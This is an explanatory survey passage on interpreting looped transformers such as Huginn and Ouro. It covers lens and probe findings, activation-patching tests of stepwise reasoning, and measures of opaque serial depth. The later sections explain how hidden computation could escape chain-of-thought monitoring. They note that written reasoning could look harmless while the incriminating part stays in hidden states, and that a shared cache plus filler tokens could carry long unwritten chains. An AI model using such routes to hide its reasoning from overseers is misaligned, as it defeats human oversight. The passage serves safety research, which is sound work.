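Sharma and Vu trained models of 44 and 129 million parameters with four loops, scored every loop and removed the rescaling between loops. By the fourth loop, the hidden states had average lengths of 39,207 and 56,051. Adding a small penalty for length kept the averages at 17 and 22.

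The long states also made later loops nearly useless for prediction. A sideways step of length 10 rotates a state of length 50 by about 11 degrees, but rotates one of length 50,000 by only about 0.01 degrees. In the smaller model, perplexity was 5.58 after one loop and 5.59 after four. With the length penalty, it fell from 5.22 after one loop to 5.00 after four.

Sharma and Vu varied the length of the final state in the released Ouro-1.4B by a factor of 100, and the error hardly changed. This confirms that Ouro's readout ignores length, though Ouro rescales its states between loops, which should prevent the same runaway growth. When they reset the states in their own models to their first-loop length, the predictions barely changed, so the length was probably not carrying anything important. Still, the finding shows that training on every loop's prediction does not make everything that passes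 to the next loop visible in the readout.

*The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026) reports a similar separation in a looped model with 30 million parameters. The model learned 2,000 invented facts, each linking one of 200 entities to another, and had to follow chains of up to ten of them. The correct answer usually became the top-ranked token after one loop for a single fact and after four loops for a chain of ten. In the loop where this happened, the gap between the two leading tokens typically changed by 5.8 to 8.0 logits (raw scores before softmax). In other loops, it changed by a small fraction of a logit.

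Some of this suddenness comes from ranking, because an answer that gains gradually still takes first place at one moment. But ranking doesn't fully explain the size of the jump, since changes were rarely as large even in loops where the answer was close to first place but did not reach it. Lam-Muir concludes that the sudden change happens in the readout, where a previously invisible computation becomes a stable answer. The state kept moving afterwards, but about 96% of the movement (by squared distance) only changed the state's length, which the readout ignores.

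The intermediate entities in a chain never passed the test Lam-Muir had set in advance for being readable through the output matrix. The model still answered nearly all the chains correctly, so a lack of readable intermediate results is weak evidence against multi-step computation. Some entities may have been unreadable because they appeared and disappeared before the measurement at the end of a loop, since a model that covers ten facts in four loops must handle several in one loop.

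The study is a single-author preprint, and AI models assisted with the analysis and writing. Its two training runs used the same random seed. Lam-Muir withdrew an earlier claim that the state slows down when the answer appears, after checks showed that the effect came from the state's length. Another claim, that the state's direction turns sharply at that moment, narrowly missed its preset threshold when measured after the output rescaling. No experiment tested whether the model uses the event.

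Intermediate results can be easier to read in models that feed hidden states back along the sequence. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studied Coconut and a related method, CODI. On two logic tasks, the models could almost always give the same answers without the silent steps. On school mathematics, they did use the silent steps. When their answers were correct, the researchers could recover a complete known solution from the ten leading tokens at each step in up to 65–93% of cases, depending on the model. For a problem solved by 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70, the leading tokens included 30, 40 and 70 in that order. Both methods train on written solutions, which probably makes the silent steps more readable. The loops in Huginn and Ouro had no such step-by-step examples to imitate.

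### Predicting a wrong answer with a probe

A probe does not need the output matrix, so it can detect information that a lens misses, but an inspector has to choose in advance what to look for. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) asked whether the hidden states predict, before the model answers, if the answer will be right. The model was a version of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking with additional reinforcement learning, and the main task was a set of artificial logic questions.

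In an earlier test, the probe used all the text before the line marked as the final answer, but 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then. Kirin therefore used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion by that point. The probe received hidden states from three layers in all four loops, averaged over the tokens.

The measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one:

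$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(s_{\text{correct}}>s_{\text{incorrect}}\big)$$

with ties counting as half. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a high value does not mean that a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of being right.

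On the first set of questions, the probe scored 0.758. Token confidence, the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote, scored only 0.515. The test included 412 answers, 45 of which were wrong.

Much of the difference may reflect the difficulty of the questions. The length of the prompt and the number of proof steps reached 0.686 on the same answers without any hidden states. Kirin then ran a second test on 1,164 new questions, with more information about each question in the comparison:

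| Information used, second test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

The gain of 0.053 from adding hidden states had a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so it may be zero.

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question controls for difficulty. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, but this success came mostly from pairs where the wrong answer arrived sooner. In the other pairs, it scored the right answer higher 52% of the time, which is about chance. The probe may therefore be detecting that the model is about to answer too early, rather than an error in its logic.

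Kirin also trained DeBERTa, an ordinary language model, on the visible text of the same 48 tokens, and it did about as well as the probe. It scored 0.770 on the first set, against the probe's 0.758, and 0.719 on same-question pairs from the second set, against 0.740. DeBERTa's result on the first set is fragile, since it fell to 0.523 when Kirin judged each response by its first final answer instead of its last. Still, the study gives little reason to think that the hidden states contain a warning absent from the text. Same-question tests on GSM8K and on the original Ouro-2.6B-Thinking were inconclusive.

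Another experiment compared the loops by testing how often probes could pick the best of several finished answers, where guessing would succeed 28% of the time. At layer 8, the probes succeeded 40% of the time in the first loop, 56% in the second and 63% in the third. A probe trained on the fourth loop worked nearly as well on the first loop as a probe trained on the first, so the loops seem to store this information in much the same form, but more weakly in the early loops. These success rates call for some caution because probes trained on shuffled labels also beat chance, scoring 33–42%, and Kirin could not find out why.

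Looping is not necessary for such a signal. Probes on MiniCPM-2B, an untied model, picked the best answer 54% of the time on a larger collection, compared with 63% for Ouro. The models differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to looping. Kirin also tested seven ways to improve Ouro's answers by pushing its states in directions suggested by probes and related methods, but none consistently raised its success rate.

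## Testing whether the loops carry out steps of reasoning

A probe or lens may find an intermediate result that the model never uses. The result could be left over from an earlier stage of the calculation, or follow so directly from the prompt that almost any network would represent it. To find out whether the model depends on the result, a researcher has to change it inside the model and check whether the answer changes to match.

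Researchers usually test whether the loops carry out steps of reasoning with activation patching. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the standard form, in which the researcher runs the model on a correct prompt, stores its internal states and copies one of them into a run on a corrupted prompt. If the correct answer returns, the copied state carried information that the model needed. The researcher can also copy a state from a second prompt into a normal run and check whether the answer changes to the one implied by the copied state.

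### One patch on a two-hop question

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, give the example of asking for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The first hop leads from the song to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and the second leads from Lennon to Yoko Ono. In the simplified format of their experiments, the prompt would have three tokens: Imagine, performer, spouse. The model predicts the answer at the last token.

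Suppose that a model with two loops makes one hop in each, and that a probe decodes "Lennon" from the state at "performer" after the first loop. The researcher runs a donor prompt, "Heroes, performer, spouse", whose bridge is David Bowie and whose answer is Iman. The researcher then copies only the donor's state at "performer" after the first loop into the same place in the "Imagine" run and lets the second loop finish. As a control, a second donor prompt uses "Jealous Guy", another Lennon song.

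| Hypothesis | Answer with the "Heroes" donor | Answer with the "Jealous Guy" donor |
|---|---|---|
| Loop 2 looks up the spouse of the singer in the patched state | Iman | Yoko Ono |
| The model works from the other tokens, and "Lennon" is a by-product | Yoko Ono | Yoko Ono |
| Any foreign state disrupts the calculation | something else | something else |

The copied state cannot already contain "Iman" as the answer to the question, because "performer" comes before "spouse" and the model cannot attend to later words. But it may contain both the title "Heroes" and the singer, so the second loop could be starting again from the title. Replacing only the part of the state that represents the singer makes this less likely. In a model with more loops, the researcher can repeat the patch after each loop to see when the model no longer uses the singer.

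### One head in many loops

In a looped model, an attention head may do something different in each loop. Researchers therefore have to specify the loop as well as the layer when they report what a head does, and the loop, layer and position when they patch an activation.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* describes a three-layer model that follows chains of relations between entities. At the position where the model writes its answer, an attention head attends one relation further along the chain in each loop. The head always selects the next relation and only its target changes, so a researcher who examined a single loop might wrongly conclude that it always reads one particular position. This is a smaller change than switching to a different operation, and Olszowiec and colleagues likewise found mostly stable roles.

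The looped transformer in *Beyond the Training Horizon* receives no loop number, so its hidden states have to indicate which relation comes next. The study identifies a signal for this by averaging, over many examples, the difference between each relation's state just before the model uses it and its state two loops later. It tested the signal on the fourteenth relation in a sequence, although the model had trained only on inputs of up to 12 tokens. When the relation's state was replaced with the later version, the model skipped that relation, and accuracy on that step fell to 9.4%. Adding the average difference restored accuracy to 93.8%, the same as without any intervention, while a random change of equal size left it at 9.4%. Two states can therefore represent the same relation but differ in whether the next loop will use it, and a probe that only identifies the relation would miss that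 difference.

Changing the weights is a less precise test. Deleting a head removes it from every loop, so a drop in accuracy does not show in which loop it mattered. Overwriting the head's output in one loop at a time does show this, because it leaves the weights unchanged for the other loops. Editing a stored fact has similarly wide effects. Kohli and colleagues explain that if an untied model stores the fact about Lennon's spouse only in its early layers, later layers cannot look it up for a second hop. A looped model returns to the same layers, so one edit should change the fact for both hops, along with anything else those weights do in any loop.

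Researchers often study untied models with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions in a large dictionary. They hope each direction stands for one recognizable feature. No published study appears to have applied sparse autoencoders to a looped transformer. Such a study would have to check whether a dictionary learned from one loop also fits the others, and whether a feature has the same effect in every loop.

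### Questions about facts stored in the weights

Kohli and colleagues trained small models on an invented world of 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 facts. The models saw every fact on its own, but the two-hop questions in training used only 95% of the facts. The test questions combined facts from the remaining 5%.

A four-layer model that ran once and an untied eight-layer model both failed this test completely. The four-layer model succeeded with two loops and learned faster with four. The model trained with four loops first memorized its training questions, then answered new questions about familiar combinations of facts, and only much later in training combined the isolated facts.

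To see why the untied model failed, Kohli and colleagues corrupted the first entity and relation, then restored the original state at the first relation, one depth at a time. In the untied model, the bridge entity for the isolated facts became readable only from the seventh of eight layers, too late for the second hop. In the looped model, restoring the state at any layer of the first loop helped recover the answer, and the second loop could use the same weights for the second hop. This supports their explanation, but the restored state also contains information about the first entity, so an effect at the earliest layers may come from that information rather than from a bridge entity the model has already worked out.

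They then tested longer chains with 200 entities and 10 relations, adding one more hop to the training questions each time the model reached 95% accuracy. A model trained with six loops learned chains of up to 13 hops and could answer 17-hop questions when it ran more loops. With extra loops, a model trained with eight went from 16 hops to 24. Models trained with four loops or fewer gained nothing from extra loops. Running too many loops also did harm, as the correct answer's lead over the next-best answer grew and then shrank.

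An earlier version of this experiment seemed far more successful. Models trained on up to 40 hops did well on 80, which looked like very long hidden reasoning. Kohli and colleagues took a 60-hop question and replaced its hidden states one at a time with those from another 60-hop question. Only changes near the last few relations had much effect on the answer. In that dataset, a relation could lead from several entities to the same one, so different paths merged and the last few relations nearly determined where a chain ended. The researchers rebuilt the data so that each relation led from every entity to a different one, which made the answer depend on the whole chain. The results for 17 and 24 hops come from the rebuilt data.

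*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* provides stronger evidence that such a model uses its intermediate results. It patched the six-loop model that Kohli and colleagues had released, using ten-hop questions. The donor question had a different starting entity but the same remaining relations. At the start of a loop, the study replaced only part of the state at one position $p$:

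$$h'_p=h_p+P\,(h_p^{\text{donor}}-h_p)$$

Here $P$ keeps only the directions that a probe uses to tell entities apart, so the rest of the state stays as it was.

The model gave the donor's answer in 79–97% of cases when loops 2 to 5 were patched, 67.5 to 81.6 percentage points more often than with random patches of the same size. In loop 1, random patches also produced the donor's answer 51% of the time, so patching gives little information about that loop. When the donor had reached the same entity by a different route, the model kept its original answer in over 99.5% of cases, so swapping states between questions does not in itself disrupt it.

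When the patch came in one of the first four loops, the donor's answer almost never appeared before the end of loop 5, so the model was not simply reading a finished answer from the patched state. After one more loop, probes usually found the donor's next two entities, sometimes the third and hardly ever the fourth. The model therefore carries out successive steps, two or three per loop. The study tested only one set of trained weights, repeating the patches with different questions but not with newly trained models.

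### A walk around sixteen nodes

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) puts all the facts in the prompt instead. Each prompt lists the connections of a 16-node cycle in random order, names a starting node and asks which node lies a given number of steps ahead, from 1 to 15. The researchers know every node along the way, but they never scored the model on those nodes during training.

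The experiment compared a looped model that runs four layers eight times with an untied model with 32 layers. Both have an effective depth of 32, but the looped model has 3.2 million parameters and the untied one 25.7 million. The table shows how many of five training runs, which differed only in their random seeds, solved the task for all 15 distances.

| Training | Looped | Untied |
|---|---|---|
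| Learning rate 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.001, with predictions also scored at layers 8, 16 and 24 | not tested | 2 of 5 |

Sesodia and colleagues emphasize the first row, where the untied model fails under identical training. The other rows show that the untied model can also learn the task, so the main advantage of looping here is that training works at a wider range of learning rates. Neither model did well on cycles of 32 nodes. The looped model solved distances of up to six, zero and one step in its three runs, and the untied model never solved distances greater than one.

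On this task, the looped model is easier to follow than the untied one. Probes at the position just before the answer found the nodes of the walk in order, at roughly one per loop for an eight-step question. A model with eight layers and only four loops carried out several steps per loop. In the untied model that learned at the lower rate, probes usually found no node beyond the start for about 25 layers, then found all the remaining nodes within the last few.

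One exception was a looped model with two layers and 16 loops, which answered 99% of eight-step questions correctly even though probes never found steps two to seven. In most of the other looped models, the logit lens showed the final answer but not the nodes before it. Probes also continued to find a node for about two loops after the walk had passed it, while the model's own output gave it almost no probability, so a node that probes can read may no longer be in use.

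The patching test used a donor prompt with the same cycle but a different starting node. The researchers copied the donor's states at the position before the answer and at the answer's first digit. On six-step questions, patching after the second loop gave the donor's answer at least 97% of the time in three of five looped models. A fourth needed a patch after the sixth loop. The fifth, which was only 76% accurate without a patch, gave the donor's answer 46–70% of the time.

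This shows that the copied states determine the answer, but not that the model uses the node it has reached. The states could equally carry the donor's starting node or its final answer. A second test separates these possibilities by using a donor with the same starting node but a different cycle. If the state holds the current node and later loops look up the next connection in the prompt, the patched model should follow the donor's cycle for some steps and its own cycle for the rest. Only one of the five models did this more often than chance, and in at most 19% of cases. The patching results therefore don't fully support Sesodia and colleagues' claim that the model uses its staircase of intermediate nodes.

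The three-layer model in *Beyond the Training Horizon* passed a test of this kind. When the researchers replaced the state at its answer position with one from a donor run, the model applied its own next relation to the donor's entity. Looped models can evidently learn to look up one step after another, but a readable sequence of steps does not guarantee that a model has learned to do so.

### Patterns that look like reasoning

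In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested two well-known claims about Coconut and CODI. The first is that Coconut's silent steps search a graph by keeping several routes open and gradually concentrating on the right one. The second is that CODI's silent steps serve as a scratchpad for arithmetic. The evidence for the second claim is that intermediate results can be read from those steps with the logit lens. Both models feed hidden states back along the sequence, so the results do not apply directly to looping in depth.

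Aswal and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 small on each task, including a control with the same training schedule as Coconut but learned pause tokens in place of the fed-back states. The control showed the same search pattern as Coconut. In arithmetic, its states matched the known intermediate results more often than CODI's did. Feedback therefore cannot be what produces these patterns. The researchers also removed the silent steps from the trained models:

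| Accuracy with / without silent steps | Graph questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 / 97.8% | 35.7 / 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0 / 80.0% | 41.8 / 25.6% |
| Pause-token control | 95.4 / 95.6% | 26.4 / 21.4% |

On the graph questions, the models did just as well without the silent steps that supposedly performed the search. Patching the original silent steps into a run on a corrupted prompt also recovered none of the original output. On GSM8K, the silent steps did matter, and for Coconut and CODI, restoring all of them together recovered more of the original output than any other patch. The study therefore refutes the search explanation for these models, but not the idea that silent steps can do useful work.

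Aswal and colleagues add that silent steps a model can do without may still have some influence. Amplifying certain directions in those states up to 100-fold changed some answers to graph questions, but it also took the states far outside their normal range, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. They also warn against trusting sparse features based on appearance alone, citing a study of an untied model in which word-like directions suggested a strategy that interventions did not confirm.

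Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, report a learned search algorithm that runs over successive steps. Like Coconut, their model feeds its final hidden state into the next position rather than looping over depth, and they explicitly leave looped transformers for future work. It is still a useful comparison because every silent step uses the same weights.

Cheng and Zhang trained four-layer models on graph questions of three to six hops and tested them on seven to twelve. The clearest results came from a version that had to answer from its six silent states without access to the prompt. They swapped two connections in the graph so that the other candidate answer became correct, then copied one silent state from the altered run into the original. Copying an early state could change the answer if the swap was near the start of the chain, but swaps further along took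 effect only through later states. A search that moves outward from the start should produce this pattern. The pattern was less clear when the model could also see the prompt while answering.

Cheng and Zhang then looked for the parts of the model that carry out the search. Eight of its 20 attention heads and feed-forward networks, the same eight at every step, were enough to reproduce 90.9% of the full model's choices on the longer questions. Random sets of eight reproduced 55.8%, and guessing between the two candidates would reproduce about 50%. To remove a component, they replaced its output with its average output at that step, which allows for components that behave differently from one step to the next.

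Cheng and Zhang's work also suggests why Aswal and colleagues' models could do without silent steps. Both studies used graph questions derived from the ProsQA dataset. Cheng and Zhang found that ProsQA's method of generating graphs tends to give the correct candidate fewer incoming connections, and that their own pause-token model relied on this clue. Coconut may have learned a similar shortcut.

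### What carries over to language models

The looped models in these experiments have tens of millions of parameters at most, compared with Huginn's 3.5 billion. Each was trained on a single artificial task in which every question has a known sequence of correct steps. The experiments show that a looped transformer can learn to pass intermediate results from loop to loop and use them, but not that predicting ordinary text teaches a model to do this, or that one loop of Huginn or Ouro corresponds to one step of reasoning. Even among the small models, the number of steps per loop varied with the task and the training.

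Sesodia and colleagues do not claim that their staircase would form in ordinary pre-training, which provides neither a correct node at every step nor practice at every distance. They suggest the lack of both may partly explain why Lu and colleagues found so little evidence of reasoning steps in Huginn. The choice of tools may also matter, because Lu and colleagues used lenses, and in the small models probes detected far more than the logit lens did. Huginn's random loop counts could also make it less likely to learn a fixed schedule of steps.

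The methods should transfer to larger models better than the findings, though negative results are harder to interpret there. If a patch leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have ignored the patched state, or it may have obtained the same information another way. In Huginn, later loops may also undo a patch before it affects the answer, because the model usually settles at the same fixed point wherever it starts. A researcher could patch the last loops or repeat the patch in every loop, but repeating it would no longer show when the model used the information.

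None of these studies patched Huginn or Ouro. Ouro is easier to start with, because its loops carry the prompt only in the hidden state and Wang and Reid have already found a word to test. When they asked about the currency of the boot-shaped country, they found "Italy" in Ouro's second loop. A researcher could replace that part of the state with the corresponding part from a question about Japan. If Ouro then answered "yen", and random patches of the same size did not have that effect, the readable word would be part of how the model reached its answer.

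## Measuring how much sequential computation can stay unwritten

An inspector who cannot decode a looped model's hidden states can still work out how many dependent steps the model can perform before it must output text. This limit depends mainly on the architecture, so a developer can calculate it before training.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why reading a chain of thought can reveal misbehavior. Models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, though further training could remove this habit. Hard enough tasks also require them to write it out, because of the way information moves through an ordinary transformer.

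In an untied model, a result can return to the first layer only through a written token. If the model has 60 layers, a chain of unwritten steps must therefore end by layer 60, no matter how many tokens it crosses. To carry out a plan with thousands of dependent steps, such a model has to write intermediate results in the text repeatedly.

Korbak and colleagues caution that although the text must contain information that the model uses, people may not be able to understand it. They expect it to be understandable mainly because pre-training on human writing leads models to use words in their usual senses. The written reasoning could also look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the hidden states, and some harmful actions may not need long reasoning.

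In a looped transformer, text is no longer the only route from later layers to earlier ones. When Huginn runs 32 loops, the output of the last layer in its recurrent block returns to the block's first layer 31 times before the model produces a token. The argument still gives a limit, though a higher one, if we count layer applications instead of layers. Huginn's prelude, loops and coda add up to 132 layer applications. An unwritten chain of computation can pass through at most that many, as long as each loop reads only its own cache entries.

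Korbak and colleagues describe both Huginn and Coconut as designs that "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts". That description fits Coconut better, since it can take as many consecutive steps without writing a token as the developer allows. Huginn has to emit a token after every 132 layer applications.

### Counting the longest unwritten path

Layers are a poor unit for this ceiling, because engineers disagree about what counts as one and because some kinds of layer do more sequential work than others. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, borrow a measure from complexity theory instead. They treat the model as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each, and define the depth of a function $f$ as

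$$\text{Depth}(f)=\min_{C}\ \max_{P\text{ in }C}\ \text{Length}(P)$$

Here $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes $f$, and $P$ is a path through it from input to output. The length of the longest path is the number of operations that must happen one after another. Taking the minimum over circuits keeps a wasteful program from making a function count as deep, and the size limit rules out giant lookup tables. The opaque serial depth of a system is the largest such depth between one human-readable point and the next.

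Transformers spend much of their time adding up long lists of numbers. A circuit can do this in few rounds by adding pairs at the same time, then adding the resulting sums in the same way. Four numbers take two rounds, and $n$ numbers take $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer takes two operations (multiply, then set negative results to zero). The second takes four, because it also needs two rounds of addition, and the output takes three, for a total depth of at most 9.

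Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is probably hopeless, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, with $T$ for the length of the text in tokens:

| Model | Bound | At maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
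| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times the parameters of the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, and doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that finds a bound on depth in seconds, though its bounds are 27% to 29% higher than their own. The program gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses about as many parameters per token. The mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers, and most of its parameters were in experts that run in parallel, which adds little depth.

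Changes of architecture can matter far more than size. With $L$ layers, hidden states of $D$ numbers and $T$ tokens, the bounds grow roughly as follows:

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | $L(\log T+\log D)$ |
| Recurrent neural network | $(L+T)\log D$ |
| Coconut with $T_c$ silent steps | $L\,T_c(\log T+\log D)$ |
| Lasting memory made of hidden states | no limit from $L$, $T$ or $D$ |

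A looped transformer with separate cache entries for each loop belongs in the first row, with its effective depth in place of $L$.

All these figures depend on which points count as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to the user. For a looped model, the result depends almost entirely on this choice. If the word that a lens recovers after each loop counted as a readable step, Huginn's opaque serial depth would shrink to little more than the depth of one loop. But the lens is not a bottleneck in the way that a written token is, because the next loop receives the whole hidden state, including whatever the lens misses.

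### Redwood's rule for a readable step

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a stricter rule. They developed it at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that wants companies to disclose how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow. They call the result NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A step counts as readable only if it meets these conditions:

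- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, which includes code, images and audio as well as prose.
- Its outputs come only from the vocabulary learned in that way. This excludes Coconut's hidden states, new tokens with no human meaning, and blends of several tokens.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as a different kind of data.

Sheffield and colleagues also require that training never send corrections backward through the tokens, although it does send them backward through hidden states. They think the other conditions already imply this, but they state it separately because they consider it important.

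The condition about different kinds of data closes a loophole. A developer could translate each final hidden state into a long block of English, translate the English back and feed the result into the next pass. All the information would pass through words, but the words would only encode the hidden state.

Ordinary training after pre-training does not change NLS depth, even if it garbles the chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues defined the measure this way so that a company can determine a model's NLS depth before training it. As a result, a low NLS depth does not guarantee readable text. For example, they suspect that models that revise a whole passage of tokens at once would reason less legibly than models that write one token at a time, but many models of the first kind still have a low NLS depth.

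They also use a larger unit than Brown-Cohen and colleagues do. Each operation may be any function of two 32-bit numbers, so it can combine several of Brown-Cohen's simpler operations. Gemma 3 1B has a bound of 1,954 in the larger unit and 4,490 in Brown-Cohen's, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable. The essay *13 Arguments*, which suggested 10,000 serial operations as a threshold for "neuralese", counts only about five operations per layer. By that count, Huginn with 32 loops performs about 660.

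### Huginn's depth at 32 and 64 loops

For an ordinary transformer with $L$ layers, hidden states of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

$$\text{NLS depth}\approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big)$$

For Gemma 3 1B, this gives 1,976, very close to their detailed bound.

Huginn's hidden states have 5,280 numbers, and Geiping and colleagues trained it on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Since $\lceil\log_2 5280\rceil=13$ and $\log_2 4096=12$, each layer has a depth of 4 × 13 + 12 + 17 = 81. A longer version of the formula, which uses the actual sizes of Huginn's attention heads and feed-forward network, also gives 81 and shows where the depth comes from:

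| Step within a layer | Numbers to add up | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Computing queries, keys and values | 5,280 | 13 |
| Comparing a query with a key | 96 | 7 |
| Adding up values from all positions | 4,096 | 12 |
| Combining the attention heads | 5,280 | 13 |
| First feed-forward matrix | 5,280 | 13 |
| Second feed-forward matrix | 17,920 | 15 |
| Everything else | – | 8 |

With 32 loops, Huginn applies 132 layers and has an NLS depth of about 10,700. With 64 loops, it applies 260 layers and reaches about 21,000.

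Sheffield and colleagues report that no open model that reasons in a chain of thought exceeds 17,000. By the approximation, Huginn exceeds that figure at 52 loops, so a small research model from 2025 can run deeper than any of the open reasoning models they examined. This is consistent with their report, because Huginn's developers never trained it specifically to reason at length in writing.

The approximation leaves out some parts of Huginn. The adapter that combines the state with the prompt adds up 10,560 numbers in every loop, which takes 14 more rounds, or about 450 operations over 32 loops and 900 over 64. Huginn also rescales its states more often than the formula accounts for, and choosing a token at the end takes a few dozen operations. But a carefully designed circuit could save some rounds elsewhere. The figures of 10,700 and 21,000 are therefore estimates, accurate enough only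 for a rough comparison with 17,000.

A looped model is not necessarily deep. At the same text length of 4,096 tokens, the formula gives a depth of about 4,200 for the larger Loopie and 3,500 for the untied model it was built to outperform. Both figures may be too high, because the formula assumes a wider feed-forward network than a single expert usually has.

Depth has otherwise grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found that the NLS depth of open models rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If developers keep increasing training compute fivefold each year and divide it evenly between larger models and more data, depth should grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. An operator can nearly double Huginn's depth by raising the loop count from 32 to 64.

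### How a shared cache can lengthen the path

The ceiling of 132 layers holds only if a token in its first loop reads what earlier tokens stored in their first loop. *LoopCoder-v2* points out that keeping separate entries for each loop makes the cache grow in proportion to the loop count, so developers have a reason to let loops share slots. Huginn can share slots without retraining, but a token in an early loop can then read what earlier tokens stored in later loops.

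Take a version of Huginn with eight loops and a cache with four slots. Loops 1 to 4 fill the four slots, and loops 5 to 8 overwrite them in the same order. Suppose that the model writes three tokens, A, B and C:

1. Token A goes through four loops. At the start of its fifth loop, the model stores new keys and values for A in slot 1, replacing those from A's first loop.
2. Token B reads slot 1 in its first loop, so it begins with a result that already took four loops to compute. After four more loops, the model stores B's updated keys and values in slot 1.
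3. Token C reads slot 1 in its first loop and then goes through all eight loops before the model picks the next token.

This chain is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 loops long, although no token went through more than eight. With separate slots, the longest chain across the same three tokens would be eight loops.

Each further token adds four loops. With Huginn's usual 32 loops and four slots, slot 1 ends up holding the entries from loop 29, so each further token adds 28 loops, or about 9,000 operations on Redwood's scale. A chain across 100 tokens could reach about 900,000 operations.

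The tokens along this path still appear in the text, but they could be filler that reveals nothing about the calculation, while the intermediate results pass through the cache. Korbak and colleagues' argument then fails even if we count layer applications, because the length of an unwritten chain depends on the length of the text.

Geiping and colleagues recognized that when early loops read the later loops of previous tokens, the computation becomes deeper than the loop count. Sheffield and colleagues state that NLS depth then grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The version Redwood Research published in September 2026 did not yet mention this.

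Other shortcuts have the same effect. One is to start each new token from the previous token's final state, as Huginn can. Another is to keep only the cache entries from the last of Ouro's four loops while the model generates text. An operator can adopt any of these after training, so a figure for depth means little without a description of the cache and of whether the figure covers one token or a whole answer.

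This path is theoretical, and no published experiment shows a model using it to reason. There are reasons to doubt that Huginn uses it. During training, Huginn processed all the tokens of a text together, loop by loop, so it could not learn to use the path. Its states also tend to settle at fixed points that do not depend on where they started, so the entries from loop 29 may contain little more than a finished representation of each token. A model trained by reinforcement learning on text that it wrote with a shared cache might learn to use the path, because training would reward any use that improved its answers.

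### Equal depth, unequal ability

An untied model can do anything that a looped model of the same effective depth with separate cache entries can do. For example, stacking 32 copies of Huginn's recurrent block, with an adapter in front of each, would produce an untied model with exactly the same outputs. Most untied models cannot be turned into looped ones in the same way, because their layers differ. Looped models are therefore a restricted class of deep models, with less freedom in what each layer can do.

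Sheffield and colleagues give the example of replacing a 120-layer model with one that runs 60 layers twice, which leaves the depth about the same. On this view, the looped model is no more opaque than the original and has half as many distinct layers to study.

The argument is correct about what the two kinds of model can compute, but it doesn't cover what they learn in training. In Zhu and colleagues' arithmetic test, where neither model wrote out its steps, three layers looped four times did far better on the longest expressions than 12 separate layers with the same effective depth. Having to reuse the same layers led to more unwritten calculation on this task, which repeats the same operation.

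The loop count is also easier to change than the number of layers, since an operator can raise it without retraining the model. Sheffield and colleagues consider the greatest depth used in practice the most important figure to track, but say the greatest depth at which a model could readily work well would also be informative. For a looped model, that depth may be much greater than the depth used in practice.

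Depth is a poor guide to what a model can work out without writing intermediate steps. Llama-3-8B, with 32 layers, solved most sums of the form A + B − C in a single pass, while Huginn, at an effective depth of 68, failed on most questions such as (9 + 8) * 2. The questions were different, and Huginn had much less training, but its greater depth did not make up for the gap in training.

The measure can be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with 61 layers, runs two rescaling procedures in every layer. Each procedure adds 100 operations to the model's depth, for a total of 12,200 across all layers, but it handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it cannot carry out any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call the model's high score a flaw in their definition and hope that a better measure will account for the amount of computation along a path as well as its length.

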